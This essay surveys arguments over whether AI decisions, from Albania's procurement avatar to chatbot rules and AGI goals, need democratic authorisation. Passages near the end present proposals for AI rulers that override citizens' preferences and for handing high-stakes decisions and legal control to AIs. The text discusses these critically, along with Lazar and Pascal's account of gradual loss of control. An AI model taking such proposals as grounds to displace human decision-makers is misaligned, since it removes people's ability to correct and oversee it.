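# Should decisions made by advanced AI answer to the public, and by which procedure?

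## Which decisions AI systems make, and what legitimacy means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are used in decisions that bind people who had no say in how the systems work. Courts use software that scores defendants for risk, lenders and employers use it to sort applicants, and a handful of companies write the rules for what a chatbot will and will not do for a very large number of users. Whether the public must authorise such decisions is partly a question of political philosophy, since philosophers have long asked what entitles a state to rule. It also concerns AI research, because someone has to choose the systems' goals. Some writers hold that the people a decision binds must have a say in it. Others require only good results, or only that a human makes the final decision. Still others think that individual choice and existing law already provide enough control.

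"Decision" can mean four different things here, and much of the disagreement depends on which one a writer has in mind. A ruling on an individual case settles what happens to one person or firm, such as whether a claimant gets a benefit, a defendant is released before trial or a traveller gets a visa. A public policy choice affects a whole population at once, as when a region divides its health budget between hospitals and home care. The general rules of a widely used AI model determine what it helps with, what it refuses and how it handles disputed subjects, across millions of conversations that no official sees. The fourth kind is the choice of long-term goals for systems far more capable than people, which has yet to be made.

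### What AI systems decide now

Albania is the best-known recent case of a government announcing that it would hand decisions to a machine. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced an AI-generated avatar called Diella as minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods, works and services. Decisions on tenders, the competitions for state contracts, would leave the ministries and be "passed into the hands of Diella", as quoted in IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. Each contract award is a ruling on an individual case, since one firm wins and the others lose.

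DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella among its members. The decree made Rama himself responsible for the virtual minister, and the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that the system had a real decision-making role. The avatar was still giving users simple answers on the government's online services portal. A commentator in Kosovo Online's *Avatar modeled after an actress becomes part of the Albanian cabinet* pointed out that the officials who sign off on tenders make the final decisions.

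The plans have since grown, though the system to carry them out does not yet exist. In a 2026 statement on the Albanian Government's website, Rama said that Diella would take over drafting technical specifications, calculating price ceilings, and reviewing and evaluating offers, using data on bidders from more than 40 public registries. But he also said that the country was only now ready to start building the system. Ministries had stopped running tenders, as he had promised, but the work had gone to a state purchasing body, the Central Purchasing Operator, and not to Diella. On 17 November 2026 he presented a new model of centralised procurement, which Kokonozi (2026) covered for the public broadcaster in *Rama*. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes a modest role for AI in analysing risk and preparing documentation.

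In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama says the finished system's process will be "manually auditable" and that anyone with concerns will be able to check it by hand, including after a second system, Gjoni, joins the first. But a losing bidder who finds a mistake also needs someone with the power to cancel the award, and in these remarks Rama does not name a person or body with that power.

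The Albanian plan also extends slightly into public policy. A technical specification and a price ceiling set what the state will buy, and the most it will pay, before any firm makes an offer. Setting them is a much smaller policy decision than dividing a health budget, but it shows how a system that a government introduces to judge cases can end up shaping policy too.

Bail decisions are an older example than Albania's. COMPAS, a tool from the American firm Northpointe, gives judges a risk score for a defendant awaiting trial. The judge still decides, but *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) describes the arrangement as in effect a transfer of power from the state to the firm, whose design choices now influence who is jailed before trial.

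It is easier to say who decides a model's general rules. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, each publish a document that sets out how their models should behave. Anthropic released a new version of its own in January 2026. Each company adopts its own document and can amend it. A user who dislikes a rule can complain or use a different product.

No comparable example exists for the long-term goals of systems far more capable than people. These goals are worth treating separately because the usual remedies may not be available. A court can reverse a bail ruling and a new government can rewrite a budget, but people may find it much harder to correct a goal once a system that outperforms them is pursuing it.

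### Single decisions and standing rules

Almost every ruling on a case applies a rule that somebody chose earlier, and democratic control may apply to either. Suppose that a risk tool scores 1,000 defendants, of whom 200 would commit an offence if the court released them. With a low threshold for detention, the tool flags 300 people: 150 who would offend and 150 who would not. With a higher threshold, it flags 150 people, of whom 110 would offend and 40 would not. Moving from the low threshold to the high one spares 110 people who would not offend from jail and releases 40 more who would. No fact about any single defendant can show which threshold is right. The threshold is a policy that applies to all 1,000, and it may be stored in a settings file that neither the judge nor the defendant has read. Stone and Mittelstadt use this trade-off between the two kinds of error as an example of a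 question on which reasonable people will differ, because the answer depends on contested judgements about how imprisonment affects people's work, health and relationships, and how wrongful imprisonment harms a community.

Their model for dividing decisions is insurance. A parliament and its regulators decide who may sell insurance, how much capital a seller must hold and which kinds of discrimination are unlawful. The insurer then sets each customer's premium within those limits, without a public vote on each contract. Members of the public can also make individual decisions themselves, as jurors do when they reach a verdict under laws they did not write. So "democratic control of AI" might mean that the public sets limits through its representatives, that members of the public decide individual cases, or both, and an argument for one does not automatically support the other.

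The same distinction applies to Diella. The 450 pages of specifications for the new procurement system are much closer to standing rules than any single award will be. Rama says that local experts worked on them and that the World Bank reviewed them.

### Legitimacy

Power is legitimate when its holder is entitled to exercise it. Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a relation between those who wield power through an automated system and those they use it on. A court's use of a scoring tool could therefore be legitimate while a landlord's use of the same tool is not. They follow the philosopher Seth Lazar in separating three questions about power, which are who holds it, how they use it, and what they use it for. Legitimacy concerns the first question, such as why a particular magistrate, rather than someone else, decides a person's bail conditions.

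Stone and Mittelstadt complain that writers on automated decisions keep substituting other questions for the question of legitimacy. One common substitute is public acceptance. The sociologist Max Weber explained systems of authority by people's belief in them, and many social scientists have followed him in calling an institution legitimate to the extent that the public believes it is. Public acceptance is worth measuring, but it is different from legitimacy in Stone and Mittelstadt's sense. If someone says that the police have no business identifying suspects by facial recognition, a poll showing public support would not refute her. The public can also be mistaken. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect such mistakes to be especially common with automated systems, because people stop re-examining an institution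 once it is part of daily life, computation seems objective, and trade secrecy keeps outsiders from looking inside. They still give acceptance some weight, since an organisation that needs public support can come under pressure to change.

Other writers treat legitimacy as a matter of how good the decisions are. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan argue that limits on a system's predictive accuracy can undermine its legitimacy. Ari Waldman makes fairness a key requirement, and Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron look to the expertise and efficiency that justify giving power to government agencies. Stone and Mittelstadt reply with the example of an excellent investor whose friend wastes money on impulse purchases and risky bets. The investor cares about her friend and would manage his finances fairly and better than he does, but this does not entitle her to take over his bank account.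 By the same reasoning, a firm that removes every bias from its hiring software uses its power better but still has to justify having it.

Some philosophers, among them Joseph Raz and Richard Arneson, have defended the view that power is legitimate when it achieves the right ends better than any feasible alternative would. Stone and Mittelstadt know this view and reject it, but someone who holds it deliberately is not confused. The example of the friend is also less decisive than it looks. The friend owns his money, so he already has a claim to decide what happens to it, but a health budget has no such owner and someone has to divide it. One can agree about the friend and still wonder whether competence might count for more when the decision is collective from the start.

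Legitimacy is only one of the things that matter. The apartheid government of South Africa was illegitimate, but its police were still right to enforce the law against murder. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, the use of AI raises a new question of legitimacy when automation creates a new relation of power, either because a new party such as Northpointe has joined or because the existing party can now do something substantially different. An employer that already has a lawful power to hire may therefore not need new permission to screen applicants with software.

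### Authority, coercion and two kinds of justification

Power takes different forms, and the differences affect what needs justifying. Authority is the standing to give commands that create a duty to comply. A teacher who tells a pupil to hand in her homework has, within limits, given her a reason to do it. Coercion restricts what people are free to do, whether or not anyone commands them, as when police hold someone's arm. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, apply this distinction to a self-driving car that will not exceed a certain speed. The car gives no order, and the passenger has no opportunity to disobey. If this is coercion, they add, the person or organisation that set the limit is the one who coerces, and the car is only the means. They think coercion is the more pressing worry, and much of the case for democratic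 authorisation depends on it.

There are also two ways to defend any procedure, democratic or not. An instrumental justification appeals to the quality of the results. For example, a town might let its residents choose the bus routes because they know where they need to go. That argument would weaken if a machine could predict the ideal routes more accurately than the residents. A non-instrumental justification appeals to the procedure itself. Four flatmates might vote on the colour of their kitchen because each of them lives there and none outranks the others, and this remains a reason to vote even if one of them has a much better eye for colour.

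### Alignment, and whose goals

Alignment means making an AI system act on the goals and limits chosen for it. Steingrüber and Baum divide this into the technical problem of building a system that reliably keeps to a given set of constraints and the normative problem of deciding what those constraints should be. They include constraints from law and ordinary manners as well as morality, and the normative problem also covers which should give way when they conflict. For example, an AI assistant that refuses to buy its owner meat may be a complete technical success, but whether anyone was right to give it that constraint is a normative question.

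Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. Raters usually see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns each answer a score r. Under a standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean a fifty-fifty choice and a one-point lead means that about 73% of raters would pick A. The developers then adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher scores. The model's values come from the raters' choices rather than from a written list, so they depend on whom the developers hire as raters and what instructions they give them.

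A model constitution is a written statement of how a model should behave, used to train the model. OpenAI calls its own a specification. Anthropic introduced the method in 2022 as constitutional AI. In its original form, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft using a written principle and revises it, and the developers train the model on the revisions. The model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its judgments replace many that human raters would otherwise have to make. One advantage of a constitution is that outsiders can read and dispute its principles, although publishing a principle does not guarantee that the model follows it.

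Steingrüber and Baum argue that RLHF and constitutions both belong to the technical half of the problem and work with any source of values. A panel of philosophers could dictate what the raters in RLHF should prefer, and a whole population could vote on the text of a constitution. They therefore consider it a mistake to think of RLHF as the democratic method because it asks many people, and of a constitution as the method for experts. This seems right in the abstract. In practice, a developer can't use either technique without some answer to the normative question of which values the system should follow, so if nobody else supplies one, the developer chooses.

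The economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Avital Balwit (2022) show in *Aligned with Whom?* why better engineering cannot settle the matter. They distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it pursues society's goals and takes account of everyone it affects. In their first example, Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves race out of the training data to avoid racial bias. The program picks up the bias anyway from names, addresses and schools, which is a failure of direct alignment because Ted didn't get what he wanted. In the other example, Mark builds a recommendation system that keeps people engaged on a social network, as he intended, but makes political polarisation much worse. Mark learns of this and changes nothing. Better engineering would help Ted, but it would only make Mark's system serve his goal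 more faithfully, at the expense of people who never agreed to it.

Even if an AI system pursues society's goals instead of its operator's, there is no single list of those goals for an engineer to look up. Korinek and Balwit take their benchmark from welfare economics, where a social welfare function combines every person's well-being into one ranking of outcomes. There are many such functions, and they can rank the same policies differently. Suppose one policy gives two people 10 and 2 units of well-being, and another gives them 5 each. A function that adds up the units ranks the first policy higher, 12 to 10, while one that counts only the worst-off person's units ranks the second higher, 5 to 2. Choosing between the functions means deciding whose interests count and how much. Korinek and Balwit accept that the ideal is out of reach and that only a partial ranking is available in practice.

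The interests of operator and society could also diverge in Albania, where a procurement system might do exactly what the government wants and still treat small firms badly or cost taxpayers more than it should. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give those interests, which raises two questions. The first is whether the public must authorise such decisions, or the rules behind them, or whether something else can entitle a company, an expert or an AI system to decide. The second is, if the public must authorise them, what procedure would let millions of people who disagree reach an answer.

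## The case for democratic authorisation

Many people who think the public must authorise an AI system's rules start from the fact that people disagree about values. Thoughtful people differ over whether eating meat is wrong and how much an extra year of life is worth at 85, and they often still disagree after hearing each other's reasons. Steingrüber and Baum think that noticing this should make people less sure of their own answers. Nobody has even settled whether such questions have correct answers, whether the same answers hold for everyone, or how a person could find them out.

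Writing rules for an AI system makes the problem worse, because morality, law and manners can conflict. Taking food from a supermarket's bin, for example, may be morally fine but illegal. Someone has to decide which reasons matter in each situation, how strong each one is and what they support overall. People who agree about morality and about manners may still disagree about whether manners can ever outweigh morality.

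If a developer could prove that a rule was correct, it could answer any complaint with the proof. Steingrüber and Baum call such a proof a theoretical justification. Nobody has one, which leaves what they call a justificatory gap. Defenders of democracy propose to fill it with a political justification, namely that the people the rule affects had a say in it. But voters have no proof either, so the defenders still have to explain why having a say makes up for the lack of one.

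### Four premises about coercion

Steingrüber and Baum consider whether coercion explains why AI needs democratic authorisation. On their analysis, a defender of democracy has to show that an AI system's rules can coerce people, that this coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure can justify it, and that an expert procedure cannot prevent or justify it. They find problems with all four premises.

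When an assistant refuses to buy its owner meat, the people who wrote the rule limit her only indirectly, but indirect limits can be coercive. In an abusive relationship, for example, one partner can coerce the other just by limiting what she can do with her bank account. Whether the assistant's rule coerces the owner depends on how easily she can still get meat. If she can easily buy it herself or through another assistant, the refusal is no more coercive than a supermarket that sells only vegan food. If using that assistant has become the standard way to shop, or the law requires it, she can't buy meat without great trouble, so the rule does coerce her.

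The same test applies to the car that cannot exceed a certain speed. If only one manufacturer fits the limiter, a driver who dislikes it can buy a different car. If the law requires it in every car, nobody can drive faster, and the legislature is coercing drivers. So the first premise is true of only some systems. It is most convincing for rulings such as bail, where the person can't take her case elsewhere. For a chatbot's general rules, whether it holds depends on how easily users can switch to another system.

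The second premise is that coercion is wrong unless someone can justify it, and that uncertainty about values removes the obvious justification. Steingrüber and Baum see a tension between these ideas, since people who are so unsure about values may have no right to be sure that coercion is wrong. They suggest in reply that people can be more certain about some values than others. Someone can be confident that locking up an innocent person is wrong and still have no idea whether eating meat is wrong.

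A bigger difficulty is that a developer might justify a rule without either a proof or a vote. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord have proposed a way to act under moral uncertainty, called maximising expected choiceworthiness. It weights how good or bad an action is on each moral view by how likely that view is to be right. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70% chance that buying meat is harmless, in which case an assistant that refuses to help a user buy it does the user 10 units of wrong. The developer sees a 30% chance that buying meat is a serious wrong, in which case helping does 50 units. The expected wrong is 0.7 × 10 = 7 for refusing and 0.3 × 50 = 15 for helping, so the assistant should refuse, even though the developer thinks buying meat is probably harmless.

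The user can reasonably ask where the 30% and the 50 came from, because people who disagree about meat will disagree about those numbers too. Steingrüber and Baum say that a defender of democracy must either criticise the method or show that it gives the wrong kind of justification. The second reply seems more promising, because the developer, like the investor with the careless friend, may have good reasons for a choice and still not be entitled to make it for someone else.

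The car is easier to justify. Speeding endangers pedestrians, and few people think anyone needs a driver's consent to stop him from endangering others. But reasonable people disagree about whether the limit on a given street should be 20 or 30 miles an hour, so the need for public authorisation is clearer for the exact figure than for having a limit at all.

The fourth premise, about experts, is weaker for personal decisions than for collective ones. Steingrüber and Baum point out that experts could prevent coercion by always giving people a choice of several differently aligned systems, or could try to justify coercion with a method such as expected choiceworthiness. Offering a choice works well for shopping assistants, but not for a regional health budget, which can only be spent once, or for pedestrians, who do not choose the rules that the cars around them follow.

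That leaves the third premise, that a democratic procedure can justify coercion. Suppose the assistant that refuses to buy meat has become the only practical way to shop, and its users vote 60 to 40 to keep the rule. The minority still can't buy meat, just as if a panel of philosophers had imposed the rule. A defender of democracy has to explain what the vote gives the minority that the panel's decision would not.

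### Public equality

The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2011) argues in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that a society must treat its members as equals in a way that each of them can see, a principle he calls public equality. A wise ruler might give everyone's interests equal weight, but citizens who disagree about justice would have no agreed way to tell, whereas they can all see that they have an equal vote, whatever they think of the result. The 40 who lost the vote on meat know that their judgement counted as much as anyone else's, which they could not say if the panel had decided.

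Christiano thinks democracy is valuable in itself, but only under certain conditions. He compares it to pleasure, which is usually good for its own sake but may have no value when a sadist enjoys someone's pain. If an assembly bars one innocent citizen from voting in the next election or two, that decision has no authority because it violates the equality that the assembly's authority comes from. The same is true of decisions that violate core liberal rights such as freedom of conscience. On this view, a majority could not authorise a public AI system to silence a religious minority, however fair the vote.

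Christiano's argument from public equality counts against rule by a machine as well as rule by other people. He bases the claim to a say on people's interests in correcting for the biases of those who would otherwise decide for them, in feeling at home in their society and in having others affirm them as equals. An AI system that decided everything without regard to anyone's judgement would leave everyone equally without a say, but it would do nothing for these interests. Even if it weighed everyone's welfare equally, people who disagree about what equal weight means could not all see that it was doing so.

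The standard counts even more clearly against a developer that sets binding rules for everyone, since only a few employees then have a say. A government that uses AI can meet the standard if an elected assembly openly chooses the rules. The bail threshold in a settings file is a harder case because, even if an elected government's officials chose it, defendants who can't find out what it is can't see whether it treats them as equals.

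### Freedom from subordination

In *The Pecking Order*, his book on hierarchy, the Berkeley philosopher Niko Kolodny imagines an ideal state that gives people everything they can fairly demand and uses force only when it has a good defensive reason, according to James Wilson's (2024) review. People would still want to know what entitles this state to rule them. Kolodny thinks this is because some people in it stand above others, and everyone has a claim against being ranked as an inferior in power, authority or regard, which includes respect and courtesy.

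Some inequalities of this kind are harmless. They matter less when they are brief, when people can escape them, when officials have no more discretion than their job requires, or when the people under a power have an equal opportunity to influence it. Kolodny uses this last condition to reconcile equality with having officials at all. A citizen is not below an official if the people as a whole control the official and each citizen has equal influence over the people as a whole. Control here means that the people can choose who holds office, constrain or overrule officials, and give them instructions that they follow.

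In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) notes that Kolodny connects this ideal with freedom, since a person without superiors has no other individual as a master. Pettit belongs to the rival republican tradition, which objects to domination. A person is dominated, in this sense, when someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere in her choices, even if, like a kind slave owner, he never uses it. Kolodny doubts that anyone could be free of domination, because other people, at least when acting together, always have some power to interfere.

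Kolodny's argument is harder to apply to a machine than Christiano's. Kolodny (2025) says in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* that only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to one another. On this view, an AI system can't be anyone's superior, so replacing officials with software might seem to remove the complaint.

In *Rule by Automation* (2022), Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram make a similar case about domination. A police officer who may search people on "reasonable suspicion" can largely act as he likes, while a red-light camera has no will and nobody needs to flatter it. Their argument works best for systems that apply fixed rules. A language model that has to interpret "reasonable suspicion" may be much less predictable than a camera, even if it has no will.

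In *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule*, Luise Müller (2023) replies that automation limits how some people can use their power over others but leaves that power with whoever deploys the system. Sparks and Jayaram consider a similar objection and accept that a bank's lending algorithm can simply carry out the bankers' will. They think a public system can avoid this if the people's representatives introduce it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it weighs only factors that everyone can accept. So even their defence of automation depends on democratic control over the people who set the rules.

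This makes it fairly clear that a developer's staff have to answer Kolodny's complaint when people cannot avoid the company's system and lack equal influence over its rules. A government has to answer it when voters cannot overrule or redirect the officials who run the system. Both have to answer it even though software produces the individual decisions.

The most difficult case is an AI system that no human controls. Kolodny recognises that a hierarchy can exist without a master. In a caste system, a person can rank below every member of a higher caste even though none of them gives her orders. An AI system that punished attacks on white people more severely than attacks on black people would create this kind of hierarchy, whoever or whatever ran it. But if the system treated everyone alike and answered to nobody, it is hard to see who would rank above whom. Christiano's argument would still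 apply to such a system, but Kolodny's would apply mainly to the people who gave it power, because they made that choice for everyone else.

### Why scale matters

AI systems might also weaken democracy by taking over many decisions, even if each handover looks reasonable. Suppose a region's health service makes 1,000 spending decisions a year and hands 100 of them to an AI system that elected politicians cannot redirect. A new government can still change the other 900. If the service hands over 800, an election can affect only 200, even though everyone's vote still counts equally.

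Ministers already leave most decisions to civil servants, and voters keep control as long as a new government can overrule the civil servants and give them new instructions. Their control therefore depends on the share of decisions that an election could still change, not the share that software makes. Some independence from voters is also normal. Kolodny defends fairly independent judges and central bankers, although Wilson thinks this may conflict with Kolodny's own demand that the people direct their officials. Giving most of a government this much independence would be a much larger exception.

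Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, also suggests that less powerful systems may not need public endorsement to be legitimate, but that systems making decisions for a whole country or across borders may. Democratic processes can show that people have actively endorsed a principle, in addition to any argument that the principle is justified.

In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal explain how a society might lose control without ever deciding to. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median person. Such a system would probably be better than most people at designing and enforcing rules, so clubs, schools, workplaces and government agencies would all have a reason to use it. If it carried out its tasks very well, people would be tempted to let it choose the tasks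 and then set their priorities. Eventually they might give it blanket authority because problems were arriving too fast for people to handle.

A formal power to overrule the system might not prevent this. Lazar and Pascal cite decades of research on automation, in fields from manufacturing to algorithmic trading, as evidence that people are bad at supervising an automated task and stepping in at critical moments. They conclude that people must be able to control AGI and must also be expected to do so in practice. The comparison with politics is imperfect. A factory operator may have seconds to notice a fault, while a parliament has months and an opposition party with a strong motive to find mistakes. But that advantage disappears if the opposition relies on the same system for information and advice.

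### Deciding whether to build it

Lazar and Pascal think that the public should decide whether anyone builds AGI before it decides what rules AGI should follow. AGI would change everyone's life, and a few people at a few companies are choosing to pursue it. A company's board can't represent everyone AGI would affect, even if the company has an unusual structure meant to serve the public. Most public debate has been about guardrails. Lazar and Pascal consider guardrails necessary but not enough, because debating them means assuming that the technology is coming. They point to human cloning as evidence that societies can slow or stop a technology if they choose to.

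Inventors have changed how everyone lives without asking for a vote, and many democrats see nothing wrong with that, so Lazar and Pascal are too quick to call it "self-evidently undemocratic" for companies alone to decide whether to build AGI. Their better argument is in their account of gradual delegation. If AGI could end up doing most of the governing, the public might lose the power to reverse the decision to build it. Few other inventions raise this problem, and it gives the public a reason to decide early. The example of cloning offers limited reassurance that a ban on AGI would hold, because AGI promises far larger profits and far more help to governments, which would put the ban under much more pressure.

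If the public does say yes, Lazar and Pascal think the public would need more than a chance to offer opinions. A company that invites public input still controls the agenda and decides where the input is welcome. They expect the public interest to conflict with investors' interests on questions such as which training data to use, and the investors to win when tens of billions of dollars are at stake. Besides strong public oversight, they want a publicly funded programme of AI development that serves only the public interest. The American government's National AI Research Resource could be a start, but they say it would need at least ten times the commitment.

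### Justifying the procedure

Any democratic procedure has rules, such as who may vote and how to count the votes, and these also rest on values that some people reject. Steingrüber and Baum describe this as a bootstrapping problem, since a vote can't justify a decision if nobody can justify the rules of the vote.

Christiano's critic Corey Brettschneider raised a related worry, that public equality is itself controversial. Christiano replies that it requires only democratic rights, basic liberties and a minimum income, and he thinks people in advanced liberal democracies already broadly agree on these. This is a decent answer for a public system in one such country, but it is less convincing for a chatbot used worldwide, including in places where many people reject some of those rights. Public equality also leaves some choices open, because different voting rules can give people an equal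 say and still produce different winners.

Other approaches also face the bootstrapping problem. Someone has to decide who counts as an expert before a panel of experts can be formed, and a developer that uses expected choiceworthiness has to choose the probabilities. The problem is a reason to be modest about what a vote can prove, but it gives no reason to prefer experts. An equal vote also has an advantage when people don't trust each other's judgement, because nobody has to accept that someone else knows better.

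### When people agree on too little

Another objection is that people with very different values may agree only on rules too vague to guide a system. Almost everyone might accept that an assistant should respect its users and avoid serious harm, but those rules don't settle whether it should buy the meat. Someone has to fill in the details, and Steingrüber and Baum warn that doing so brings back the threat of unjustified coercion. *Justice After Identity* (2026) describes a similar risk in the models themselves, which may settle on safe abstractions instead of deciding whose interests have to give way.

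This is a serious problem for anyone who wants unanimous agreement, but less so for someone who accepts majority rule, because a vote of 60 to 40 gives a definite answer about meat even though the voters still disagree. But under majority rule, the same people can keep losing. If 70% of users belong to one community and 30% to another, and each votes as a bloc on 50 of a model's rules, the smaller group could lose all 50 votes. Christiano calls such a group a persistent minority and says that its existence violates public equality, because its members have equal votes but no real means of affecting the result. He suggests giving it partial autonomy or strong rights to be consulted. For an AI model, partial autonomy might mean letting the smaller community set its own rules on matters that mainly concern its members.

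The public and experts can also share the work of filling in the details. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that the public could identify the reasons that matter and experts could add any it had missed, or that experts could handle some situations and the public others. But if experts set the weight of each reason, they could decide much of the outcome while the public appeared to be in charge. For example, everyone may agree that extra years of life and relief from pain both matter in a health budget, but how much money goes to each depends on the weights.

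### Who the people are

A national election has a list of voters, but a model that serves the whole world does not. One option is to give a vote to everyone whose interests the decision affects, and another is to give it only to those subject to the rules. The two groups can be very different. For example, a car's speed limit restricts its driver, but pedestrians may die if the limit is too high. An AI assistant's rule on meat restricts its users, but it could also put farmers out of business.

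Steingrüber and Baum describe democratic approaches as giving a say to all stakeholders, for instance everyone a system affects directly or indirectly. Their argument from coercion supports giving a say to a smaller group, because the rule about meat coerces the shoppers and not the farmers. Kolodny's argument also favours those subjected to power. Giving pedestrians a say in the speed limit therefore needs a different justification, most obviously how much they have at stake.

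Christiano thinks equal votes are most clearly right in a "common world", where nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. Many countries come close to this because their people depend on the same laws, courts, schools and public services. A chatbot's users usually don't, since a person in Lagos and a person in Oslo may use the same model and share little else. On his account, the case for giving them equal votes on all the model's rules is therefore weaker than the case for equal votes within each country.

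Even so, Christiano thinks that Canadians, Mexicans and Europeans should have some say in what happens in the United States, and he hopes the world will eventually become a single political community. Until then, he wants states to negotiate on behalf of their citizens. For an AI model, this might mean that each country sets the rules that mainly affect its own people and governments negotiate the rest.

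The decision whether to build AGI is hard to divide up in this way, because people everywhere have a great deal at stake if Lazar and Pascal are right about its effects. A referendum in the country where the developers work would leave out most of those people. Negotiation between states would include more of them, but Christiano accepts it as a way of giving people a say only if governments really represent their citizens and stronger states don't take unfair advantage of weaker ones.

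## The case for letting experts or the AI itself decide

The problem of who gets a vote disappears if the right to decide depends on competence. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, and modern defenders of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, would limit the political power of badly informed voters. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites the political scientist Robert Dahl's reply that no group of people has ever shown the knowledge and virtue that ruling requires. But an AI system far more capable than people might one day seem to have the knowledge.

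### A ruler that has read everything

Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, imagines an AI system governing by its own judgement of justice and the common good, an arrangement he calls algocracy, or rule by algorithms. The AI has read everything that has been digitised, from Confucius to patents and medical databases. This record favours some groups over others, but the AI has also read the critics of those biases and can correct for them. Citizens' votes or data show what they want, but the AI doesn't have to do it. If most residents wanted to close a clinic because they disliked the minority who used it, the AI could decide that their preference deserved no weight.

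Suppose democracy is valuable only for its results, such as peace, prosperity and respect for human rights. Lechterman says that if an AI ruler achieved all of these more reliably, anyone who held this view consistently would have to see handing over power as a moral obligation. Current systems are biased and easy to hack, and future ones might manipulate people, but those are reasons to wait until engineers have fixed the problems. Someone who cares only about results can still worry about an irreversible mistake, so the AI would have to be more reliable at avoiding rare disasters as well as at governing in ordinary years.

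Other people value democracy because it expresses social equality. Giving a monarch more power than everyone else suggests that the monarch is wiser or matters more. Lechterman doubts that this argument rules out letting the AI decide. The AI would obviously be smarter than people, but it would not live among them as a member of society or collect privileges from them. This is a good reply to Kolodny's argument about rank, but it doesn't answer Christiano's argument from public equality.

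### Handing over the largest decisions

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) recommends something similar for the real world, with AIs eventually taking most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, argues that developers can design an AI to be virtuous, whereas evolution shaped people without regard to morality. AIs could also be much more intelligent than people, and during very rapid technological change some decisions might have to be made faster than any person could make them.

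The essay also argues that the AIs should revise their values through philosophical reflection, because moral mistakes will do far more harm as technology advances. One example comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, while critical-level theories count an extra life as good only if its welfare is above a certain level. Totalism ranks 1,000 people with 1 unit of welfare each above ten people with 10 units each, by 1,000 units to 100. A theory with a critical level of 2 gives the smaller population 10 × (10 − 2) = 80 and the larger one 1,000 × (1 − 2) = −1,000, which is worse than having nobody at all. A civilisation that filled space with people according to the wrong theory could therefore do enormous harm while trying to do good.

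Bentham's Bulldog sets conditions for the handover. People would need strong evidence that the AIs had no hidden aims, and the AIs would need stable preferences that changed only for good reasons. The AIs would also have to succeed at less important work, such as running a company, and then advise on high-stakes decisions for a time before taking them over.

It is hard to say how close current models come. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, written by a moral philosopher, calls them remarkably capable at some kinds of moral reasoning. But Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that most tests check whether a model matches human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios. A high score on such a test can't show that a model would know better than people when the two disagreed. *Justice After Identity* points out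 that fluent language doesn't prove moral reliability either. Greater intelligence also won't necessarily bring good values. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* notes that some philosophers think it must, while many who fear advanced AI assume that a system could be brilliant and have terrible goals.

Bentham's Bulldog compares handing decisions to AI with representative democracy, in which voters already let others decide for them. But voters can remove their representatives at the next election, and Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a full handover would eventually give AIs control of the legal system. Another suggestion in the essay is democratic in form. Digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, would get political rights and could become numerous enough to outvote everyone else. Whether that would be fair depends on whether such minds have interests of their own.

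### From government by lot to government by AI

Some democrats who dislike elections may have trouble objecting to an AI ruler. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposes lottocracy, in which citizens chosen by lot make the laws. Each policy area, such as agriculture or tax, would have its own legislature of about 300 people serving three-year terms, with 100 replaced every year. Powerful interests would have less reason to influence a member who had one vote on one subject and would soon leave. Guerrero expects the laws to be better and to follow public opinion more closely.

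In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) extends the argument to an imaginary AI called Landru. It studies the whole population through surveys or social media and proposes policies that people generally agree are far better than those of their politicians. The politicians start to copy its proposals. When one of them eventually ignores its advice, with bad results, the angry public votes to let Landru make policy automatically. Landru can respond to a change in public opinion without waiting for an election, and it doesn't need months to learn about a subject such as farming. If responsiveness and good government are all that matter, and Landru is better at both, people should use Landru.

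As Slater acknowledges, Guerrero doesn't claim that nothing else matters, so he can accept lottocracy and reject Landru if he has another reason to, such as the value of citizens governing one another. Landru's advantage over the lottery is also less certain outside the thought experiment. The philosopher Lachlan Umbers warns that wealthy interests could influence the experts who advise Guerrero's legislatures. They might also try to influence the people who build Landru or the data it learns from.

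### Moral experts and considered ideals

A more modest proposal still has people choose an AI's values, but asks those who are best at moral questions. Lohmar argues in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers* that such people exist. Someone who has prepared properly to answer a moral question is more reliable than she was before, so her future self can be her superior on that question. Lohmar thinks that moral philosophers are more reliable than other people about moral questions in general.

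Even if this is true on average, it may give a developer little help with the disputed cases. If philosophers split 50, 30 and 20 percent among three incompatible theories, at least half of them are wrong, and the developer has to decide whom to believe. Philosophers can still help by finding contradictions and explaining what a principle would imply, which doesn't require the power to choose the principle.

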